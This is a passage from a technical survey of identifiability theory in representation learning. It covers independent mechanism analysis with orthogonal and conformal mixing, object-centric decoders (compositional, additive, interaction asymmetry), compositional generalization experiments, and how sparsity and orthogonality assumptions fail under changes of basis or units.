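R is the rotation, possibly with a reflection, between the two models' sets of directions. If R only swaps or reverses axes, the models are equivalent. But at any single point R could be any rotation, because rotating perpendicular directions keeps them perpendicular. A proof therefore has to relate R at different points.

In *Some Remarks on Identifiability of Independent Component Analysis in Restricted Function Classes*, Buchholz (2023) points out an error in earlier works and argues that it cannot be repaired, because the approach is too weak to prove identifiability. The note also gives a counterexample to an earlier theorem. In 2022, Buchholz and colleagues had remarked that most earlier proofs are local and use linear algebra, whereas theirs use equations that hold across the whole range of the latents.

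### A ball on a field

Simon and colleagues illustrate the problem with the position of a ball on a field. Suppose a camera films a round ball on a plain field from above. A small move changes the picture by the same amount whatever its direction, and two small moves at right angles to each other change it in orthogonal directions. Any coordinates whose grid lines cross at right angles on the field therefore give a Jacobian with orthogonal columns. Cartesian coordinates (how far east and north of the centre the ball is) have this property, and so do polar coordinates (its distance and direction from the centre). Each polar coordinate depends on both Cartesian ones, so at most one of the two pairs can be the true latents.

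Requiring the latents to be independent can single out one pair of coordinates, but which pair depends on how the ball's positions are distributed. If they are uniform on a square that extends 1 unit from the centre in each direction, east and north are independent. Distance and direction are not, because a ball 1.3 units from the centre must be near a corner. If the positions are uniform on a disc, distance and direction are independent, but east and north are dependent because a ball at the eastern edge can't also be far north.

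If the positions follow a round Gaussian distribution, the coordinates are independent within both the Cartesian and the polar pair. The usual rule that at most one latent may be Gaussian excludes the Cartesian pair, since east and north are both Gaussian, and leaves the polar pair, even if east and north really produced the data. The rule also depends on how one records the latents. Replacing each Cartesian coordinate with its rank makes both uniform, so the rule no longer excludes them, even though the ball's positions are the same. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that for orthogonal functions one has to exclude Gaussian observations, not just Gaussian latents. With that restriction, the theory doesn't determine which pair is correct for the Gaussian field.

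In polar coordinates, every direction describes the same position at the centre, so the function from latents to pictures is not invertible there, and the column for direction shrinks to zero. Direction also jumps from 360 degrees to 0 along one line. Theorems that require a smooth, invertible function up to the edges of the latents' ranges therefore don't cover the full disc. They can cover a slice of a ring, with distances from 1 to 2 and directions from 0 to 90 degrees. If positions are uniform on that slice, distance and direction are independent but horizontal and vertical position are not, so assuming independent latents favors polar coordinates.

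### Solids and fluids

Buchholz and colleagues studied three classes of function using rigidity, a property also important in the mechanics of solids. A class is rigid if a condition on the derivatives at each point restricts the shape of the whole function. For example, if the Jacobian of a function from latents to an equal number of observations is a rotation at every point, the function is a single rotation plus a shift. Similarly, a solid that can't stretch anywhere can only be turned and moved. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that requiring the Jacobian to be a rotation everywhere is too strict to be useful, because it rules out all nonlinear functions.

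Conformal functions are less restricted, since they may also stretch equally in all directions. By Liouville's theorem, the only nonlinear conformal functions from a space of three or more dimensions to itself combine an inversion, which sends x to x/|x|², with rotations, shifts and uniform scaling.

This is enough to prove that conformal mixing is identifiable. If two conformal models explain the same data, the function h between their latents is also conformal, even when the observations are pictures with thousands of pixels. Suppose each latent can take any value in a bounded interval. Since the latents are independent, their possible values fill a box. An inversion turns a flat face into part of a sphere, unless the plane of that face passes through the centre of the inversion, so it can't turn one box into another. The function h must therefore be linear, and the theorem for linear ICA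 completes the proof. A longer calculation extends the result to unbounded latents. As in the linear case, at most one latent may be Gaussian.

With two latents, Liouville's theorem no longer helps, because for any two rectangles, some conformal function maps one onto the other. But a conformal function that moves a corner to the middle of a side opens a right angle into a straight line. Its stretching falls to zero at that corner, so the density of the new latents becomes infinite where the corner lands. If both sets of latents have densities that stay between two positive bounds, corners must therefore go to corners, and h is again linear. This removes the unknown rotation that Hyvärinen and Pajunen left in their result for two latents.

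Buchholz and colleagues also let each latent be stretched separately before the conformal function mixes them. They then have to exclude data that conformal mixing of two or more Gaussian variables could explain. This condition rules out the example from the previous section in which the mixing function turned uniform positions into Gaussian observations.

Suppose we assume only that the mixing function preserves volume, meaning that its Jacobian has determinant 1 everywhere. Then the latents aren't identifiable, even if we know their exact distribution. With two latents, for instance, we can move every point along its contour line of the latents' density, at a speed proportional to the slope of the density there. This preserves volume and the distribution but mixes the latents. Buchholz and colleagues prove that such families of spurious solutions exist for any twice differentiable density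 with bounded slope. In three or more dimensions, a volume-preserving function can also move any finite set of points to any other set of the same size.

The number of equations that each condition places on the Jacobian helps explain the difference. The table lists these numbers for three latents and three observations.

| Mixing functions | Equations at each point | Are independent latents identifiable? |
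|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 5 | Yes, with at most one Gaussian |
| Orthogonal columns | 3 | Locally; the global question is open |
| Volume-preserving | 1 | No, not even locally |

### Small changes to an orthogonal function

For functions with orthogonal columns, Buchholz and colleagues prove a weaker property, local identifiability. A class of functions is locally identifiable if smoothly deforming the true function away from the edges of the latents' ranges, while keeping it in the class, always changes the distribution of the data. A researcher who knows the whole mixing function at the start can then use unlabelled data to follow it as it gradually changes, provided they always know what it does to latents near those edges.

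Unrestricted functions lack this property. For example, such a function can rotate the positions inside a circle within the square field about the circle's center, by an angle that shrinks to zero at the circle's edge. Uniformly distributed positions stay uniform, and nothing near the field's boundary moves. Orthogonality rules out this deformation because neighboring rings rotate by different amounts, which destroys the right angles.

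The proof for orthogonal functions shows that no other deformation works either. Take the ball on the square field, with both coordinates s₁ and s₂ now running from 0 to 1, and let a deformation begin to shift them at rates X₁ and X₂. To keep the positions uniform and the columns orthogonal, the shifts must satisfy

∂X₁/∂s₁ + ∂X₂/∂s₂ = 0 and ∂X₁/∂s₂ + ∂X₂/∂s₁ = 0.

Differentiating and combining the two equations gives

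∂²X₁/∂s₁² = ∂²X₁/∂s₂².

This is the equation of a vibrating string, with s₁ as time and s₂ as position along the string. The researcher knows that nothing shifts near the edge s₁ = 0, so the string starts flat and at rest. It then stays flat, so X₁ is zero everywhere. The same argument works for X₂ and, with a more general wave equation, for any number of latents and any orthogonal function.

A researcher who doesn't know the function near the edges knows only that points on an edge stay on that edge. The string may then vibrate, and on the square field it can:

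X₁ = sin(πs₁) cos(πs₂) and X₂ = −cos(πs₁) sin(πs₂).

These shifts swirl the field around its centre and leave the corners in place. To first order, they keep the positions uniform and the columns orthogonal. For linear functions that stretch the latents by different amounts, Buchholz and colleagues prove that almost every choice of stretching factors rules out such a deformation. For a rectangular field, it is enough that the squared ratio of its sides is irrational. The square field is one of the exceptions that the proof does not cover. They expect the result to hold there too, because a shift that works to first order need not extend to an actual deformation, but they could not prove it.

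Even a complete local theorem would not rule out a spurious solution that can't be reached by gradually deforming the true one. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that typical orthogonal functions are identifiable, but some special cases are not. For example, if points are spread evenly over a globe, latitude and longitude are independent and their grid lines cross at right angles. The same is true of latitude and longitude measured from any other pair of opposite poles, so the true poles can't be identified from the data. Buchholz and colleagues consider such cases exceptional because the data must be perfectly round and the coordinates are not well defined at the poles.

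### Two theorems and an unusual clause

Simon and colleagues prove two global theorems for functions with orthogonal columns. The first assumes that the latents are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The second allows them to depend on each other, provided they are bounded and every combination of their values can occur. Altitude and temperature, for example, are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain combines a high altitude with a high temperature. On the square field, every combination of east and north can occur, even if the ball is usually in the middle. Distance and direction do not meet this condition because the largest distances occur only towards the corners.

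Both theorems also require the mixing function to be analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. An analytic function's values in any small region determine it everywhere. Strictly speaking, this excludes a pixel that doesn't respond at all until the ball reaches it, though a slight blur in the camera could restore the condition. The function must also stay smooth and invertible at the ends of the latents' ranges, which excludes polar coordinates on a full disc.

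The remaining condition, from Simon and colleagues, is that the rotation R between two models has "no purely joint variation". At any point where all derivatives of R with respect to each single latent are zero, all its mixed derivatives must be zero too. They justify this by the principle of independent causal mechanisms, because an effect that appears only when several latents vary together would not belong to any one of them.

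For bounded latents the proof runs as follows:

1. Rescale every latent to run from 0 to 1. The function h then maps a cube onto itself and takes faces to faces.
2. On a face, h keeps directions along the face within the face it maps to. This fixes one of the axes of R.
3. An edge of the cube lies on enough faces to fix all the axes. Along an edge, R can only swap or reverse them, and it is constant.
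4. At a corner, an edge leaves in the direction of each latent. All derivatives of R with respect to single latents are therefore zero there.
5. By the clause on joint variation, the mixed derivatives are zero too. Because R is analytic, it is constant throughout the cube, and the two models are equivalent.

The first four steps say nothing about the inside of the cube. To see how much depends on the fifth, replace the coordinate s₁ on the square field by

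y₁ = s₁ + 0.1 sin(πs₁) cos(πs₂).

The lines on which y₁ is constant are slightly wavy. They include the left and right edges of the field and meet the top and bottom edges at right angles. Another set of curves crosses all these lines at right angles, and y₂ is the height at which each of these curves starts on the left edge. Together, the lines and curves form a wavy grid that has right angles everywhere and covers the field exactly once. Both functions involved are analytic up to the edges, and every combination of y₁ and y₂ occurs. Yet y₁ is entangled, because it falls from 0.57 to 0.43 when the ball moves straight north from (0.5, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.75).

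The second theorem allows dependent latents, so the wavy coordinates can account for any distribution of positions that the straight ones can. Only the clause on joint variation excludes the wavy coordinates, and the theorem is false without it.

The clause comes close to assuming the conclusion. For any two bounded models that meet the other conditions, step 4 holds at the corners. If the models are not equivalent, R must vary somewhere, and since R is analytic, some mixed derivative at the corner is nonzero, which violates the clause. If they are equivalent, R is constant and the clause holds. So the clause holds for exactly those pairs that are already equivalent. Simon and colleagues describe it as ultimately a condition on each model separately, but the proof applies it to pairs. It implies that the straight and the wavy grid can't both be allowed, but it doesn't determine which one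 to discard.

The clause may be less necessary in the first theorem, because a rival must also have independent latents. When the ball's positions are uniform, the wavy coordinates (with y₂ suitably rescaled) are independent to first order in the size of the waves, since they are another form of the swirl on the square field. Buchholz and colleagues left open whether some version is exactly independent. The new theorem does not settle this, because the clause rules out such a rival by assumption.

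### 720 trained models

Simon and colleagues tested their theorems on simulated data with three, six or nine latents. The latents were either independent or dependent, and the mixing function was either conformal or a more general function with orthogonal columns. For each of the twelve combinations, they trained 30 normalizing flows with the IMA contrast as a penalty and 30 without it, for a total of 720 models. Each data set had 10,000 samples.

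All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the latents. The penalty improved recovery a great deal, and it worked about as well for dependent latents as for independent ones. Most of these scores appear only in plots. For six independent latents, Simon and colleagues also give averages and compare the flows with two variational autoencoders:

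| Model | MCC | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The results are good evidence that orthogonality helps a learner find the true latents when the data really have this structure, but they can't show that the solution is unique. If positions on the square field are uniformly distributed, the wavy coordinate y₁ has a correlation of 0.985 with the true coordinate s₁, so this rival would score as an almost perfect recovery. Simon and colleagues also report a stricter score, the nonlinear Amari distance, which compares Jacobians and is zero only if the recovered latents are equivalent to the true ones. This score also improved with the penalty, but a low average distance doesn't rule out small waves.

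Recovery was worse with nine latents. Simon and colleagues attribute most failures to the learned range of the latents folding over on itself during training. A folded model can fit well and have nearly orthogonal columns in each small region even though its overall shape is wrong. To prevent folding, they added a penalty on points near the boundary that land outside the expected range. This penalty requires some prior knowledge of the range, but the method sometimes succeeds without the penalty.

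In further experiments, they gave the learner the exact shape of the region that the latents fill. With conformal mixing, the learner recovered the latents up to the symmetries of that shape. A square's symmetries are harmless, since quarter turns and reflections only swap or reverse the coordinates. An equilateral triangle is unchanged by a 120-degree turn, which mixes the coordinates. A disc has more symmetries, including nonlinear ones. One crescent-shaped region led to two different solutions.

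The shape of the region matters so much because orthogonality alone leaves many candidates. Suppose a groundskeeper ropes off the corners of the square field to leave a disc, and the ball is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. The camera still turns each position into the same picture, but east and north are no longer independent, and some of their combinations never occur. Distance and direction from the centre are now independent and occur in every combination, except at the centre itself. The way positions produce pictures limits the candidates to grids with right angles, and the distribution of positions then determines whether the straight or the polar grid is recovered. A researcher who takes the recovered coordinates for the true ones is therefore also relying on how the data were collected.

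## What if a concept takes several dimensions or interacts with others?

Most of the theorems so far aim to recover every latent separately. Pictures of a ball that rolls freely over a table may not be enough to do this, since several coordinate grids can describe its position equally well. A weaker goal that avoids this problem is to recover all the coordinates of one ball together as a group, called a block or a slot. The learner then only has to make sure that no block mixes two balls.

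When a concept takes several dimensions, recovery means that each learned block of coordinates is an invertible function of exactly one true block. The coordinates inside a block can still be rotated, curved or mixed with each other. This is enough for many uses, such as tracking a ball, classifying it or moving it into another picture by exchanging blocks. It is not enough to isolate the ball's color, because a learned coordinate may mix color with size, and changing it would change both.

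### One object per pixel

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved that blocks are identifiable under two conditions on the mixing function. The first, compositionality, says that in any one picture each pixel responds to at most one block:

‖∂xₙ/∂zₖ‖ · ‖∂xₙ/∂zⱼ‖ = 0 for every pixel n and any two different blocks zₖ and zⱼ.

A pixel may respond to the red ball in one picture and to the blue ball in the next. Structural sparsity is stricter because its zeros must hold in every picture.

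The second condition, irreducibility, says that an object doesn't split into independent parts. Take the rows of the Jacobian that belong to a group of pixels. Their rank counts the independent ways in which those pixels can change. However one divides an object's pixels into two groups A and B, the condition requires

rank(A) + rank(B) > rank(A and B together).

The left and right halves of a ball both depend on both of its coordinates, so each half has rank 2. Their ranks sum to 4, while the whole ball has rank 2, so the ball is irreducible. Two balls in one block would violate the condition, because their ranks sum to 4 and the block also has rank 4. A fixed chest with two drawers that open independently would violate it too, since each drawer has its own pixels and its own latent. If the whole chest can also slide, the drawers share its position, and the chest becomes a single object.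 Whether something counts as one object in this theory therefore depends on how it can vary.

The proof works by counting dimensions. Suppose two balls have two coordinates each, and the learner has two blocks of size two, for four dimensions in total. If the learned decoder rendered part of the red ball from one block and the rest from the other, irreducibility implies that the red ball would use more than two dimensions. The blue ball needs at least two, so the total would exceed four. Each ball must therefore be encoded in a single block, and a block of size two cannot encode both balls.

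This argument doesn't require the latents to be independent. The theorem allows any dependence between objects as long as every combination of their properties can occur, but it assumes that the learner uses the true number of dimensions.

Brady and colleagues tested this by training 180 models on simulated data with two, three or five blocks of three latents. They penalised the compositional contrast, which is the sum of the products in the first condition. Models recovered the blocks when both this contrast and the reconstruction error were low, whether or not the latents were independent. Three existing kinds of object-based network showed a similar pattern on pictures of simple shapes. But those networks had 16 dimensions per block for objects with five properties, and their blocks also contained some information about other objects.

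### Adding pictures together

Additive decoders relax the rule of one object per pixel. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, assume that each block produces a picture of its own and that the observed picture is their sum:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

A twice-differentiable function f is additive exactly when ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 for all latents i and j in different blocks. Two blocks may affect the same pixel, but neither may change how the pixel responds to the other. Every twice-differentiable compositional function is additive, but some additive functions are not compositional.

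The case of two balls on separate tracks, with one latent per block, shows why this identifies the latents. Let v₁ and v₂ be the true latents as functions of the learned ones, ŝ₁ and ŝ₂. The learned decoder is additive too, so its mixed second derivative is zero, and the chain rule gives

0 = Σₐ [fₐ′ · ∂²vₐ/∂ŝ₁∂ŝ₂ + fₐ″ · (∂vₐ/∂ŝ₁)(∂vₐ/∂ŝ₂)],

where a runs over the two balls, and fₐ′ and fₐ″ are lists with one entry per pixel. If the four lists f₁′, f₁″, f₂′ and f₂″ are linearly independent, every factor that multiplies them must be zero. In particular, (∂vₐ/∂ŝ₁)(∂vₐ/∂ŝ₂) = 0, so at each point a true latent depends on only one learned latent.

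The theorem requires this linear independence, which is called sufficient nonlinearity. A linear decoder violates it because its second derivatives are all zero, and then any invertible remixing of the latents fits equally well. For two balls with two coordinates each, ten lists must be linearly independent, which takes at least ten observed variables, and any picture has that many.

To extend the result from single points to all pictures, the theorem also assumes that each block's own decoder is invertible and that the training positions form one connected region. If the positions formed two separate regions, the learner could switch which block represents which ball from one region to the other and still fit the data equally well.

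The experiments used small pictures of two balls and compared an additive decoder with an ordinary one over ten random starting points. In the first row of the table, the balls move only vertically, and the score is a rank-based MCC multiplied by 100. In the other rows, they move freely, and the score is the percentage of variance in each ball's position that a regression tree explains from the matching block.

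| Latents | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical positions, dependent | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Free positions, nearly independent | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Free positions, strongly dependent | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both decoders reconstructed the pictures well. According to Lachapelle and colleagues, a few bad starting points lowered the additive decoder's first two averages, and most other runs were nearly perfect. The success with dependent latents is notable because methods that rely on independence have no guarantee there.

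### When one ball hides the other

All the free-position data excluded pictures in which one ball hid part of the other. Additive decoders can't draw such pictures.

Suppose a blue ball passes in front of a red one on a black table, and consider how red a single pixel is. Let α(r) be 1 if the red ball, at position r, covers the pixel and 0 if it doesn't, with a smooth transition at the ball's blurred edge. Let β(b) do the same for the blue ball at position b. The pixel shows red only where blue doesn't cover it:

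redness = α(r) · (1 − β(b)) = α(r) − α(r)β(b).

A pixel's redness is 1 when only the red ball covers it, and 0 when only the blue ball or neither ball does. An additive decoder that has learned these three cases must predict 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 when both balls cover the pixel. It therefore draws the overlap in magenta, red plus blue, although the true picture shows only blue.

The mixed derivative of the redness is −α′(r)β′(b). It is nonzero only while the edges of both balls pass over the same pixel, so very few pixels in any given picture violate the condition. But if both balls move from positions where they miss the pixel to positions where they cover it, the integral of the derivative over those two ranges is −1, which is exactly the error in the overlap. Violations that affect very few pixels in each picture can therefore add up to a completely wrong pixel where the balls overlap.

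Many object-based networks use masks so that one object can hide another. Each block outputs an image and a mask, and a higher mask value for one block at a pixel reduces the other blocks' share of that pixel. This dependence between blocks makes the decoder non-additive, so the theorem no longer applies.

### Stronger interactions within concepts than between them

In both conditions above, parts of one object interact in a way that parts of different objects do not. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this to the principle that parts of the same concept have more complex interactions than parts of different concepts. For example, moving only the front half of a car destroys the car, but moving the whole car leaves the street unchanged.

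Two groups of latents have at most nth-order interaction if every mixed derivative of order n + 1 that involves both groups is zero. For n = 0, the definition instead requires that no pixel depend on both groups. The principle requires that different blocks have at most nth-order interaction, and that no block can be split into two parts that also meet this condition, even after a linear change of its coordinates. Compositionality with irreducibility is the case n = 0, and additivity corresponds to n = 1.

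The new case is n = 2, where functions are sums of one function per block plus products of two latents from different blocks. For example, if a lamp of brightness L shines on a fixed ball with gray level g, the ball's pixels could have the value L·g. The mixed second derivative is 1, which violates additivity, but all third derivatives are zero. According to the theorem, an invertible learner whose blocks also have at most second-order interaction recovers the true blocks, given a linear independence condition as before. The team expects the proof to extend to larger n.

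The gain in generality is limited. If the ball also moves, its pixels don't change linearly with its position, and the third derivatives are no longer zero. However large n is, the class can only approximate occlusion, because its interaction terms are polynomials, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. The interaction between the two balls is exactly zero when they are apart, so a polynomial that matched it there would also be zero when they overlap.

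Such high-order derivatives take too much computation for images, so Brady and colleagues used a substitute. Their decoder is a transformer whose attention weights determine how much each pixel depends on each block. They penalised attention from a pixel to more than one block, and added the usual penalty of a variational autoencoder, which discourages unnecessary latent dimensions. They tested the method on Sprites, where simple shapes rarely overlap, and CLEVR6, where rendered objects cast shadows and reflections. The grouping score is 100 if the pixels that depend most on each block match one true object. The exclusivity score is 100 if every pixel responds to only one block. All values are averages over three runs.

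| Model | Sprites, grouping | Sprites, exclusivity | CLEVR6, grouping | CLEVR6, exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no penalty | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Interaction penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Dimension penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Slot Attention, blocks drawn separately | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

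Most of the improvement came from the penalty on dimensions, and the interaction penalty alone made results on CLEVR6 worse. The penalty on dimensions sometimes reduces interactions too, so the two effects are hard to separate. Slot Attention, an older method whose blocks compete for parts of the image, scored highest on CLEVR6, but it draws each block separately and failed to reproduce the reflections.

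### A hierarchy of conditions

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) puts these conditions into one framework. It defines latents by how they affect the observations and assumes almost nothing about how often each value occurs. The latents may depend on each other, as long as every block can vary at least slightly around each of its values. The framework also covers pictures of two identical balls, where the mixing function is not invertible because the balls can't be told apart.

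| Type | Condition on two blocks | Overlapping objects |
|---|---|---|
| D | No pixel responds to both | Excluded |
| H₂ | Mixed second derivatives are zero | Excluded, except for transparency that adds colors exactly |
| M | In each picture, neither latent's set of affected pixels contains the other's | Partial overlap, shadows and reflections allowed |
| S | Any mixing of the blocks gives the Jacobian more nonzero entries | Allowed if the sets share few enough pixels |

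Type D is the strongest and implies all the others. H₂ implies H₃ and the higher-order versions, and S implies M in the coordinates that make the Jacobian sparsest. As with irreducibility above, each theorem also requires that no block can be split further under the same criterion. A weaker criterion permits more splits, so a theorem that assumes less separation between blocks must assume more cohesion within them.

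Type M allows the two overlapping balls, since each still has an edge that only it affects. It fails if an object is visible only through its reflection in another object. Its theorem also assumes that the effects of different latents never cancel when the learned model mixes them. A similar assumption about the learned model weakened the theorem on structural sparsity.

Type S allows for cancellation. Suppose two blocks of one latent each affect ten pixels, four of which they share. The Jacobian has 20 nonzero entries. Subtracting one column from the other could at best remove the four shared entries, leaving 6 + 6 = 12 in the new column and 22 in total, so mixing makes the Jacobian less sparse. If they shared six pixels, the new column could have as few as 4 + 4 = 8 nonzero entries, and the mixed Jacobian could be sparser, with 18 in total. For blocks of one latent, this cannot happen if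 each latent shares fewer than half of its pixels with others. There is no such simple rule for larger blocks.

The true and learned decoders produce the same pictures, so at every picture their columns span the same directions. The sparsest way to span them depends only on the data, so Type S doesn't need independent latents. Finding it is intractable, so Matthes and colleagues instead minimised the compositional contrast in simulations with two, three or five blocks. This worked when blocks shared few observations, but training ended in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

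The framework generalises the results on compositional and additive decoders and simplifies those on interaction asymmetry. It covers only part of the work on structural sparsity, because some of those theorems need independent latents, and it doesn't cover Moran and colleagues' theorem on sparse autoencoders. Orthogonal columns, the assumption of independent mechanism analysis, fit into the framework as another type but don't identify the latents by themselves. Even if the mixing function preserves all distances, the latents can be recovered only up to an affine map without an assumption about their distribution.

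### New combinations of known objects

Restricting the decoder also helps it draw combinations missing from the training data. If training pictures never show both balls in the upper half, a general decoder could draw anything for that combination. An additive decoder has learned to draw each ball in the upper half separately, so it only has to add the two pictures. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that an additive decoder draws every new combination of block values correctly, under the same assumptions as their recovery theorem. In their test with the upper combination missing, the additive decoder scored 89.5 on the unseen pictures, and the general decoder scored 73.7.

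The guarantee covers combinations of positions that appeared in training, so it doesn't apply to a ball in a place where no training picture showed it. Some combinations are also impossible. A decoder trained on pictures of the balls at positions (1, 2) and (2, 1) will draw both at position 1, even though two solid balls can't be in the same place.

Without an additive decoder, a network can fail on new combinations of latents even when the latents are already separated. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) gave networks the exact horizontal and vertical position of a blurred spot and trained them to draw it. The networks saw every value of each coordinate but not every combination, and they often failed on the missing combinations. The spot's brightness is the product of a horizontal and a vertical factor, so the picture is not a sum of a horizontal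 part and a vertical part.

Even if a decoder handles new combinations, the encoder may not recognise them. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) therefore exchanges blocks between two training pictures, uses the decoder to generate a picture from the result, and trains the encoder to recover the exchanged blocks. The paper tests this with Slot Attention on pictures of two shapes without occlusion, training on a narrow strip of the possible combinations. The learned blocks explained 99% of the variance in the true blocks for familiar combinations, but 81% for new ones. An additive decoder raised the second figure only to 83%, the exchange of blocks to 92%, and a fixed starting point for the encoder to 94%.

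Photorealistic scenes are harder. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) used rendered images of animals against backgrounds and held out some combinations from training. Encoders trained from scratch identified at least 99.8% of familiar scenes correctly. On new pairs of animal and background, two encoders trained with labels were right less than 0.01% of the time, and one trained without labels was right 7.9% of the time. On new pairs of animals that never hid each other, the three scored between 95.9% and 99.9%. This easier case closely resembles the one the simplest theory covers.

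Encoders that started from networks pretrained on large image collections did much better on new backgrounds. Such networks may already contain much of the grouping that blocks should supply. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) tested how well different representations predict whether two image patches belong to the same object. Ordinary pretrained features predicted this better than the blocks' own grouping in all but one comparison. The test doesn't measure whether either representation separates the objects' properties.

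Brady and colleagues also improved the results without more data. They exchanged blocks, as Wiedemer and colleagues had done, and searched for the latents from which the decoder could best reproduce each new image. Both steps helped with new backgrounds. For familiar animals with new textures, they could use only the search, because an animal and its texture share a block, so exchanging whole blocks can't give one animal another's texture.

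## What do these methods return when their assumptions are false?

The methods in the preceding sections rank the models that fit the data and return the one with the best score. The score may be the number of arrows, the number of nonzero derivatives, or a measure of how far the columns of the Jacobian are from being at right angles to each other. Some model always scores best, even if the true one is dense and its influences overlap, so a sparse result does not by itself show that the process that generated the data is sparse.

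### Two sensors mistaken for two sources

Suppose two independent standard Gaussian sources reach two sensors, and each sensor picks up both:

x₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and x₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

The two readings are independent, like the rotated Gaussians in the linear case. A learner can therefore fit the data with one latent per sensor, x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₂. This model fits perfectly, and its Jacobian has two nonzero entries, while the true model's has four. A sparsity penalty therefore selects it, and the learner returns the two sensor readings as the hidden variables. Each reading has a correlation of only 0.71 with either true source, and more data won't help, because both models produce the same distribution.

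Both sources affect both sensors, so the structural sparsity assumption is false and the theorems give no guarantee. This can't be detected from the output, because the fit is perfect, the latents are independent and the Jacobian is as sparse as it can be. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) doesn't distinguish the two models either, since both have Jacobians with orthogonal columns and therefore a contrast of zero.

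Non-Gaussian sources would prevent the mistake if the mixing is linear. The two readings can be independent only if both sources are Gaussian, by Comon's theorem, which Gresele and colleagues restate for orthogonal matrices like the one here.

We can measure the dependence between the readings by averaging x₁²x₂². Let both sources have variance 1, and let m be the average of s⁴. The product x₁x₂ equals (s₁² − s₂²)/2, so the average of x₁²x₂² is (m − 1)/2. For Gaussian sources, m is 3 and the average is 1, as expected for independent readings. For uniform sources, m is 1.8 and the average is 0.4. A model with one independent latent per sensor predicts 1, so it does not fit the data from uniform sources.

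A strong enough sparsity penalty can outweigh that evidence. With uniform sources, the sensor model's log-likelihood is about 0.31 lower per data point than the true model's. A learner that subtracts λ from this score for each nonzero entry will still choose the sensor model if λ is greater than about 0.15. The likelihood also no longer favors the true model if the learner can use nonlinear decoders, because Darmois's construction then gives independent latents and a perfect fit with three nonzero entries, one fewer than the true model has.

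### Sparsity depends on the basis, and orthogonality on the units

If an engineer instead records the sum and the difference of the two sensors, each divided by √2, the new recordings are s₁ and s₂. The true model now has two nonzero entries and the sensor model has four, so the same penalty selects the true sources. Only the choice of observed variables has changed, since the sources and the information in the recordings are the same as before.

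Images have the same problem. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, replacing the pixel values with the strength and position of each wave. When two balls slide along separate tracks, each changes only the pixels on its own track. But every wave extends across the whole picture, so moving either ball changes nearly every frequency that varies along the tracks. Structural sparsity therefore holds for the pixels but not for the frequencies. In a sound recording, it can instead hold only for the frequencies, because two steady hums of different pitch both affect nearly every moment but each affects only its own frequency.

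Orthogonality survives the switch to frequencies, because a suitably scaled Fourier transform is only a rotation of the observations. A change of units does upset it, as with the louder microphone earlier, and the effect can be large. Take the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), and record the second observation in units ten times smaller. The columns become (1, 10) and (1, −10). Each has length √101, and the determinant is 20 in absolute value, so the contrast is

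log(101/20) = 1.62,

up from 0. The lines along the two columns now meet at about 11 degrees instead of 90.

If the sources are Gaussian, the new units also change which model the learner picks. With the old units, every rotation of the sources gives orthogonal columns, so the contrast can't identify the right one. With the new units, the readings have different variances, and only one linear model with orthogonal columns fits them, apart from changes of order and sign. The learner therefore picks that model, which wrongly has one latent per sensor.

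### What could justify one basis or one scale?

The obvious basis is whatever the instrument records, but knowledge of the subject can be a good reason to choose another. Pixels are a reasonable basis because each one receives light from a particular place and many causes act locally. A magnetic resonance scanner, however, records spatial frequencies, from which a computer calculates the picture. A researcher who looks for sparsity in that picture presumably does so because organs occupy particular places in the body, which is known from anatomy and not from the instrument or the data set.

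Measurement noise is probably the best choice of scale. Amplifying a recording tenfold also amplifies its noise tenfold, so the signal stays the same when measured in multiples of the noise. In general, one can replace JᵀJ in the contrast with JᵀΣ⁻¹J, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. JᵀΣ⁻¹J does not depend on the basis or units of the measurements. When it is diagonal and the noise is small, errors in estimating different latents are uncorrelated.

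The noise scale depends on the instruments. If someone replaces the second microphone with one that has a tenth of the noise, the columns in noise units go from (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, 10) and (1, −10), even though the speakers and the room are the same. The noise scale is therefore a sound basis for claims about which latents a researcher can estimate separately, but a poor one for claiming that the sources influence the world independently.

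Researchers often divide each observation by its standard deviation instead. This removes the units but makes the result depend on how much each source varies. Suppose the columns are (2, 1) and (1, −2), and the sources vary equally. Both observations then have the same variance, so standardizing them leaves the contrast at 0. If the first source's standard deviation doubles, the contrast after standardizing is about 0.05, even though the original columns are unchanged.

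### Crowded microphones and tuned loudspeakers

Zheng and colleagues describe two situations in which their sparsity assumption fails. In the first, a film crew records animals in a safari park with microphones placed close together in a narrow area. Almost every microphone picks up almost every animal, so the true map from animals to recordings is dense.

In the second example, the sun's rays are nearly parallel, so they all affect the angles of shadows in almost the same way. This mechanism is simple, even though each shadow depends on an enormous number of rays. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a simple mechanism need not have a sparse structure.

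The example also violates orthogonality, since nearly identical influences have nearly parallel columns. But the problem could also be the choice of latents. No set of shadow measurements could separate rays that always act alike. Two numbers, the sun's height and its compass direction, would account for all the angles. A dense map may therefore mean that the chosen latents are wrong.

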